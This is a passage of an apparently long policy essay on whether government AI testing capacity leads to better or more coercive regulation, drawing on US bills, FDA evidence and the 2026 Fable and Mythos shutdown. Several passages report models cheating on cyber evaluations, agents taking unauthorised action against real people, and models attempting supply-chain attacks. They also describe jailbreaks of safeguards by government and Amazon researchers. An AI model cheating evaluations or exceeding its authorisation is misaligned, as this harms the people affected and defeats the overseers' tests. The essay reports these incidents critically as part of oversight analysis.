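The July version of the bill required much more capacity than it provided. The Under Secretary had 180 days to write three sets of rules. But as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the bill created the post in a single line of its definitions, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. Private verifiers would do most of the technical work, but the government would still have to decide which of them deserved a licence.

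Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill too relies on independent organisations for testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every company to accept independent monitors. With private testers, the government would need fewer engineers, but officials would still have to rule on every advanced model, including harmless ones.

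The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would require the most of the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The testing center could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs also promises civil penalties in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

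Ten evaluators at each of five companies, at the top British salary of $195,000, would cost $9.75 million a year. That is nearly the whole present budget of the American center, and would leave little for computers or for staff to read the evaluators' reports. The 18-month delay that Hashim and colleagues criticise would at least give the center time to recruit. But the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government would have few people of its own to advise it on which models to stop.

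### When a rule depends on its testers

The clearest example of this dependence is the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. It would make the government's voluntary tests compulsory, but the testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed the deadline. Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement is only as binding as the testers' capacity allows.

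Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and the center can finish 12 tests on time. The other 18 models are released untested, so the rule applies in practice to 40 per cent of releases. If the center hires enough people for six more tests, the rule applies to 60 per cent, which tightens the limit even though Congress has not changed the law.

Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, models must wait for approval, so if the regulator falls behind, even safe ones are delayed, much as wind farms have been delayed by environmental reviews. Companies would then press overworked officials to approve models without examining them properly. More testers would help with or without licensing, because a shortage of staff mostly delays useful models under a licensing law and lets dangerous ones through without it. The law also helps testers by giving them access that companies could otherwise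 refuse.

Money cannot fix every problem as quickly as these laws assume. Khan points out that there is no agreed test for loss of control, and that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not decided which incidents companies must report. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

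Capacity and limits compete when legislators trade one for the other. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing center from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That is ten times the center's current budget and more than *Radical Optionality*'s supporters could have expected a year earlier. But the draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but judged it net-negative as written because of its effect on the states. Khan warns that Congress can abolish a state law in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace it may take years to develop. Legislators could avoid much of the conflict by keeping the state laws in force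 until the federal tests work.

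## Do better-informed governments decide better?

More testers and more reports improve a government's decisions only if the information reaches officials, they understand it, it changes somebody's mind, and the new decision is better than the old one would have been. Winter and Bullock treat most of this as common sense. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of it in other fields, sometimes with randomised experiments on serving politicians.

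### Experiments on officials

The most useful experiments took place in Brazil, where directly elected mayors have wide legal powers over local services and taxes. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) worked with a national confederation of municipalities to test whether research changes what mayors believe and do.

Researchers first asked 764 officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each official could then buy the result of a real study, paying with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they paid more for large studies than for small ones. After seeing a result, the typical official moved their guess part of the way towards it, but about a quarter did not change their guess. Officials showed little tendency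 to dismiss results that contradicted their guesses, although the experiment could not measure this precisely.

The second experiment followed 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília. Hjort and colleagues invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters are cheap, and earlier trials had shown that they work. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local tax officials whether their town was sending the letters. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent were. Attending the talk raised the chance by 10 percentage points, so for every 100 mayors invited, about 4 towns adopted a policy they would otherwise have gone without.

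Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those who could. This is weak evidence against Tabarrok's view that officials respond only to what benefits them personally, though adopting a policy that brings a town more money requires little altruism.

Officials working on AI seldom get findings this easy to act on. The letters cost little and had few opponents, and several trials had already measured their effect. No one has run a comparable trial of licensing frontier models. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. I would apply to AI only the finding that politicians will listen to research and sometimes act on it. The experiment gives no reason to expect them to act when a powerful industry objects.

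Officials may also listen and misunderstand. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people at development-bank workshops and headquarters, including government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers. They asked participants to spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, showed them study results, and asked again. They then compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner, who would follow this rule:

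*new estimate* = *old estimate* + *k* × (*study result* − *old estimate*), where *k* = *v*² / (*v*² + *s*²)

Here *v*² is the variance of the person's original belief, a measure of how unsure they were, and *s*² is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points and a study finds 4. If the two variances are equal, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is four times the official's, *k* is one fifth and the estimate should rise only to 2.4.

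Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when results were worse than expected by the same amount. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the ideal reasoner would. Participants were also overconfident, placing the true effect in a range that was 31 per cent too narrow.

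In Vivalt and Coville's study, government officials started with higher hopes for the programmes than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. But researchers had much the same biases when they saw new results. A government that hires an engineer with a doctorate may therefore get different initial beliefs, and perhaps more doubt, but not someone who learns better from evidence. Presenting evidence differently may be an easier way to help officials learn from it. Participants paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

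The overconfidence probably carries over to AI, because test results for AI models are also uncertain and officials also read summaries of them. It is less clear that the optimism does, because a minister who hopes AI will revive the economy might give too much weight to a reassuring test, but an official who wants a larger agency might give too much weight to an alarming one.

### What happened when drug reviewers got more money

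Neither experiment tested what happens when a regulator hires more experts. The best-studied case of that is American drug regulation. Critics had complained for years that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved medicines too slowly. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 per cent of new applications within ten months.

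Adding staff made reviews much faster. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies, which should reassure anyone who worries that fees buy quick approvals.

Faster decisions can still be worse ones, and the evidence on safety is mixed. According to *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law later received a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or left the market, compared with 21.2 before the law. The law may not have caused the increase, because the drugs themselves may have changed over those years, as may the effort that doctors and officials put into finding side effects.

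Even if it did, patients could have gained overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years, so the gain was at least three times as large. However, they did not count harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning.

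The most contested evidence concerns the deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also worked on the staffing study, found that drugs approved just before a deadline caused more problems later. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed warnings can noticeably change the result.

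In a longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected the data and allowed for other causes. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a reputation to defend, but this doesn't make the reply wrong.

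Carpenter and colleagues convincingly explain the incentive to rush, whatever the numbers show. Anyone can see that an agency has missed a deadline, and Congress can punish it by cutting its funds. The harm from a poor decision appears years later, if at all. Under time pressure, reviewers may therefore shorten the last stage of their work, in which they consult advisers and decide what warnings a drug should carry.

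OpenAI's proposed federal law would create a stronger version of this incentive by letting a developer go ahead if government testers missed their deadline. A tester who needed two more weeks for a difficult question would have a reason to skip it. A funder who pays for more testers should consider rules like this as well as the number of testers.

The figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff does not apply to AI testing. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and companies have to give the agency evidence from clinical trials. Its reviewers see many similar applications and later find out how patients fared, so the agency can learn from its mistakes. AI testers see a few dozen models and must keep replacing their tests because the models improve quickly. Nobody can calculate how often they overlook a catastrophic danger, because no such catastrophe has happened yet.

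### Incidents that Brussels does not hear about

Information about AI often doesn't reach governments in the first place. LawAI criticises the EU AI Act's narrow definition of a serious incident, which leaves out most near misses. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems episode.

The voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap by giving developers that sign it five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. But the five days begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly may have nothing to report until outsiders discover the incident, as they did with the German wiki.

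Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn much from. An AI Office that hears mainly about harm that has already happened gets a biased sample, in which models look safe until something goes badly wrong. If its officials are as overconfident as Vivalt and Coville's participants, a long period without reports might reassure them more than it should. More staff in Brussels could ask better questions, but they would still depend on a definition of reportable incidents that only legislators or courts can change with binding force.

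### What Britain's testers have found and changed

Testing lets governments find things out without relying on a company to notice them first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to its director (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). In 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, with its American counterpart CAISI, one of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

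Some of its findings can help governments plan. It found that recent openly downloadable models trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. So when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, officials can estimate how long they have before anyone can download a similar model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would rise eightfold in the two years an American agency typically needs to make a rule.

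Other findings give officials reason not to trust test scores too much. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. It also found that agents solve harder tasks when they have more computing power, so the common practice of limiting it in tests affects the results. An official who doesn't know this could mistake a low score for evidence of safety. I think this is one of the better arguments for employing experts inside government, since a published score alone would not reveal the problem.

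The clearest evidence that government testing changes anything comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the British institute spent months looking for ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to change its products, its enforcement or the training of its monitoring systems. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company restructured its safeguards after government testers devised an attack, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack.

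All four steps worked in these cases, although companies, not governments, made the final decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts, and both gain from looking cooperative. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also describes the improvements, but it cites the same two accounts, so it doesn't confirm them independently. OpenAI also gave the British testers information and tools that real attackers lack, so attackers might never have found some of the weaknesses. Many other people were testing the same safeguards for OpenAI and might have found some of those weaknesses anyway. Even so, the descriptions are specific, and it is hard to believe that a dozen reports from skilled specialists made no difference. A UK government summary of the institute's testing reports that safeguards are improving, but that testers could still get around those of every system in some way.

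The effect on government policy is much less clear. Beaumont lists exercises and briefings that helped officials plan for emergencies, but no decision that a minister made differently because of them. The UK government (2025) said it published the *Trends Report* to improve public understanding and build trust, which is an aim rather than a measured effect. The AI Security Institute (2026) does have access to senior government. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. But access does not guarantee influence, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, told The Star that what "keeps me up at night" was how slowly governments move compared with the technology.

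One policy did change in October 2026, when the government promised the institute another £120 million (about $161 million). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to concern over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If that is right, alarming events influenced ministers at least as much as two years of careful measurement did. Experts may still have shaped the response, since ministers funded testing rather than, for example, rushing to ban something.

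Testing can also cause harm. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The institute tightened the security of its tests and published what it had learned. In new simulations, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

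This incident matters for the marginal question because it suggests that testing can cause harm, while supporters usually assume that the worst a laboratory can do is waste money. Each additional dangerous test is another opportunity for an accident. This is not a reason to shrink the institute, because skilled security engineers make such tests safer. But a funder who pays for more tests without paying for better containment could do harm.

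### The British and American budgets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026. The Institute for Progress also counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund, and puts the center's total for the year at about $15 million. That is roughly a sixth of the £66 million the British institute had before its promised increase, and the increase alone is sixteen times what Congress gave CAISI. The Institute for Progress also estimated what the center's assigned tasks would cost in staff, computing and programmes, and concluded that even a limited version of that work would need $26 million a year.

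The comparison doesn't show that the British institute is six times as useful, since CAISI's small team found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI has only about 60 per cent of the money it needs for its minimum tasks, so an extra engineer there would probably do important work, whereas the British institute may already be running its most valuable tests. On budgets alone, an extra dollar should therefore achieve more at CAISI. That advantage could easily disappear if CAISI lacks stable leadership or the independence to report what it finds.

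### The Horizon fellowship

Governments train few frontier AI experts themselves, so they have to recruit them from outside. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Founders Pledge recommends to donors, places AI and biosecurity specialists in American government offices and think tanks. More than 50 of its fellows have taken up posts, including in the State and Commerce Departments, both houses of Congress and think tanks such as Brookings. It also runs workshops and publishes career guides.

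Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and other people who work in American policy. It found that every fellow had obtained a placement and that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The charity thinks it is too early to judge the long-term effect on careers. These results show that Horizon is good at placing people near decisions, which is only the first of the four steps, but not whether an office with a fellow makes better decisions than it would have without one. A more informative study would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

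The fellowship has been criticised more for its funding than for its results. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and agencies that dealt with AI. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes and licences that would suit the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funders have a policy interest.

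The objection is reasonable, but following it strictly would rule out much of what makes the fellowship useful. Hardly anyone would pay for AI specialists in Congress without having views on AI. Congressional offices decide what work to give their fellows, and Founders Pledge notes that Horizon's advisory board includes people from both parties, but the donor still influences which kinds of expert are available. Congress could remove that influence by paying for its own specialists, as it did through its Office of Technology Assessment until 1995.

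The Founders Pledge assessment cites Senator Ted Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI as evidence of the need for experts. But Cruz has generally opposed new restrictions on AI, and his remark fits the sceptics' reply to Winter and Bullock equally well, since an ignorant legislature may leave AI alone.

### Do technical experts favour faster development?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk have almost the opposite complaint from Politico's critics. They suspect that engineers who know AI well tend to like it, and that a government full of them would therefore want to build it faster.

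A Pew Research Center survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides some support for this. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But the experts were about as likely as the public to worry that the government would regulate AI too little (56 and 58 per cent), so people can evidently be enthusiastic about AI and still want rules for it.

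Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38 per cent chose a faster pace, 35 per cent chose a slower one, and the rest preferred the current speed.

Governments don't choose experts at random, however. An agency that recruits from companies may get people who enjoyed building AI, and a fellowship whose main donor fears catastrophe may attract people who share that fear. Neither survey tracked what experts recommended once they were in government. The data therefore give little reason to expect technical experts as a group to push policy in one direction, and it is more useful to ask how a particular programme selects them.

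### Capture through expertise

Regulatory capture happens when a public agency comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, or of those who supply its expertise. People usually blame money, through lobbying or the promise of a well-paid job, but capture can also happen when honest officials lack knowledge. If a testing agency learns about dangers mainly from the companies, it will look for the dangers they already study and judge their safeguards by methods they helped design.

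Drug regulation provides evidence of a mild form of this. Large firms get their drugs approved faster than small ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 drugs and attributed the advantage mainly to regulators knowing the large firms from earlier applications and favouring drugs that were among the first for a disease. A reviewer who has read twenty applications from one company knows how it runs its trials and can read the next one quickly. This is sensible, but a small firm with an equally good drug has to wait longer.

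AI testers deal with only a few large developers, so they will become familiar with them even sooner. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its staff learn a lot from working closely with these companies. The tests could turn out not to suit a newcomer with an unusual kind of model. The institute also has some reason to avoid annoying the companies, because it needs their consent to see inside their systems.

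The companies also provide money and equipment. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the £27 million for the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The government's new biosecurity laboratory will depend on companies much more. The government is investing £100 million in it, while OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the whole package as a way to help British AI firms grow and to protect the country from threats, so officials have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

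So far the British institute has not behaved like a captured agency. Seven months after OpenAI's gift, it published its unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra. But capture through expertise would be harder to spot, because the evidence would be tests that nobody thought to run. The institute's habit of publishing its methods helps, since academics without company ties can point out missing tests.

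A legal right to inspect models would reduce an agency's need to stay on good terms with AI companies, and public money would replace the companies' gifts. But the agency would then depend more on the politicians who fund it, appoint its director and decide how to use its findings.

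## Does capacity invite coercion? The United States in 2026

In 2026 the American government went from rejecting AI regulation to forcing two leading models off the market. Sceptics of the state claim that giving officials the means to assess AI makes them more likely to intervene, and to do so unwisely or for political ends, and the year is a useful test of that claim. Winter and Bullock reply that a testing laboratory cannot forbid anything.

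Capacity could lead to coercion in two ways. Testers might report something alarming, and officials might feel obliged to act against a company they would otherwise have left alone. Or testing might itself delay a company, because a government with testers can ask it to wait until they finish. In either case, the testers' work should have played some part in the decision. So for each American action, it helps to ask who took it, on what evidence, under which authority, and whether CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was involved.

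### The dispute over military use

The Department of Defense wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February, after they failed to agree, the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using its models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that no American business had received this label before. The label also barred defence contractors from using the models in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

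None of this required testing a model. The department complained about contract terms and used its power over its own suppliers. Relations were already bad, since David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. The episode supports Tabarrok's low opinion of officials' motives, but not his case against making officials better informed, because they did this without any technical knowledge.

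### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It first offered Mythos to only 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could repair their own software. The alarm began with Anthropic's announcement rather than a government test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the central bank, called an urgent meeting of financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

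By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Kevin Hassett, its chief economic adviser, said that companies should release them only once "they’ve been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had renegotiated to reflect the administration's priorities. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The companies cooperated in the hope of avoiding something more draconian, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

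The White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already in the air. The draft order asked developers to show powerful new models to the government up to 90 days before release, and stated that participation was voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Sacks, who had by then left the White House, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing system.

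The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that cancelling the order was the more dangerous choice. If a serious AI threat arrived and there was no orderly process for handling it, they warned, a White House under pressure would devise a response in a hurry, which they called "a recipe for overreach". So by the end of May, each side had predicted that the other's policy would lead to heavy-handed government.

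Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government early access and help it choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises mandatory licensing.

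The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it lists CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only among those to consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The order also sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* warns that the White House and a few companies could therefore keep a model to themselves indefinitely. CSIS, by contrast, expected the order to change little because the major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

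### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as its restricted Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards for general use. The US government and UK AISI had helped test those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

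Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent that his researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. Soon after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding the company to give any foreign national access without government approval. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone that night. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*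 (2026).

The public evidence for this was weak. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what an ordinary defender would ask. Other security experts wrote in an open letter that the leading rival models had the same problem. Jassy had also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

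A government tester with access to an older model could probably have made this comparison within a day. An official later told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but that doesn't establish whether it ran them before or after Lutnick's letter. Officials also complained, according to a source familiar with their thinking, that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

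The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. SK Telecom, which news reports named as the company, denied any such link. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. This is a problem for the view that expertise restrains a government, because the NSA has many technical experts. But if the Post is right, the customer list mattered to the NSA at least as much as any test of a model.

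Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful too. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and often does so to keep chip-making equipment from Chinese buyers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. His letter cited a rule about such users, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes that rule as an odd basis for an order covering all foreigners. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who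 runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

CAISI appears in the public record only after the shutdown. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient, according to the official who spoke to Axios. The company then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

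Anthropic, by contrast, says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why CAISI would have kept Fable offline. Perhaps the official exaggerated CAISI's objections to make the shutdown look justified, or Anthropic exaggerated CAISI's praise, or CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed. Nothing made public suggests that CAISI's work prompted the order. CAISI's demand for further fixes may have prolonged the shutdown, but its approval may also have given Lutnick a respectable way to end it.

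### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who the partners were, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

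According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. CAISI ran more tests, and on 7 July the administration agreed to a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The restriction lasted about two weeks.

No law obliged OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. This event fits the sceptics' claim better than any other that year, because testing did become a hurdle. Lutnick could insist on government tests only because the government had testers, but their work also gave officials grounds to approve the release. CAISI's testers caused the delay if, without them, Lutnick would have trusted OpenAI's own tests, but they shortened it if he would have held the model back for longer.

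The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework for such releases. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In October, the unknowns still included which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which can test American models before release only if the companies are allowed to share them.

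### What happened to CAISI

The center lacked stable leadership throughout these events. In April the administration dismissed the center's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Burns had worked on Anthropic's technical staff, but it is unclear whether that contributed to his dismissal. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

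CAISI also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The center was later renamed CAISSI, which includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

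Some people think the new arrangement could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, which differs from the sceptics' usual fear. A center that depends on the president might exaggerate a flaw in a model from a company he dislikes, but it might also fail to report a flaw in a model from a company he favours, leaving the public unaware of a real danger. Outsiders could catch either mistake more easily if the center published its results.

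These events give a donor or an official less reason to add one more engineer, whichever view of coercion is right. A good evaluation has little effect if the director who commissioned it has left and nobody outside the government can read it.

### Licensing without a law

Conner makes the fullest case that the administration built a licensing system without asking Congress. In about three months the government decided which models needed review, who got early access to them, and when two companies could release them to the public. The order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the action against Anthropic ten days later showed every developer what might happen if it refused. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

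Licensing this way would have most of the faults that sceptics expect. The public doesn't know the standard for approval. Bove reports that Lutnick described the talks with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could cover almost anything. Conner imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or who holds back a competitor of a company his family has invested in. Conner grants that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and these abuses are hypothetical, but secret rules would make them easy to hide.

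This seems right as a description of how things stood by August, but it is weaker as an account of what capacity caused. Lutnick's letter turned a voluntary arrangement into something close to a compulsory one, and he could have sent it if CAISI had never existed. The letter relied on an older export rule and, as far as anyone outside the government can tell, on a report from Amazon. It did not invoke the executive order, whose testing process did not exist yet, and CAISI's agreements with companies gave CAISI no power to withdraw a model.

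### Crude action for want of expertise

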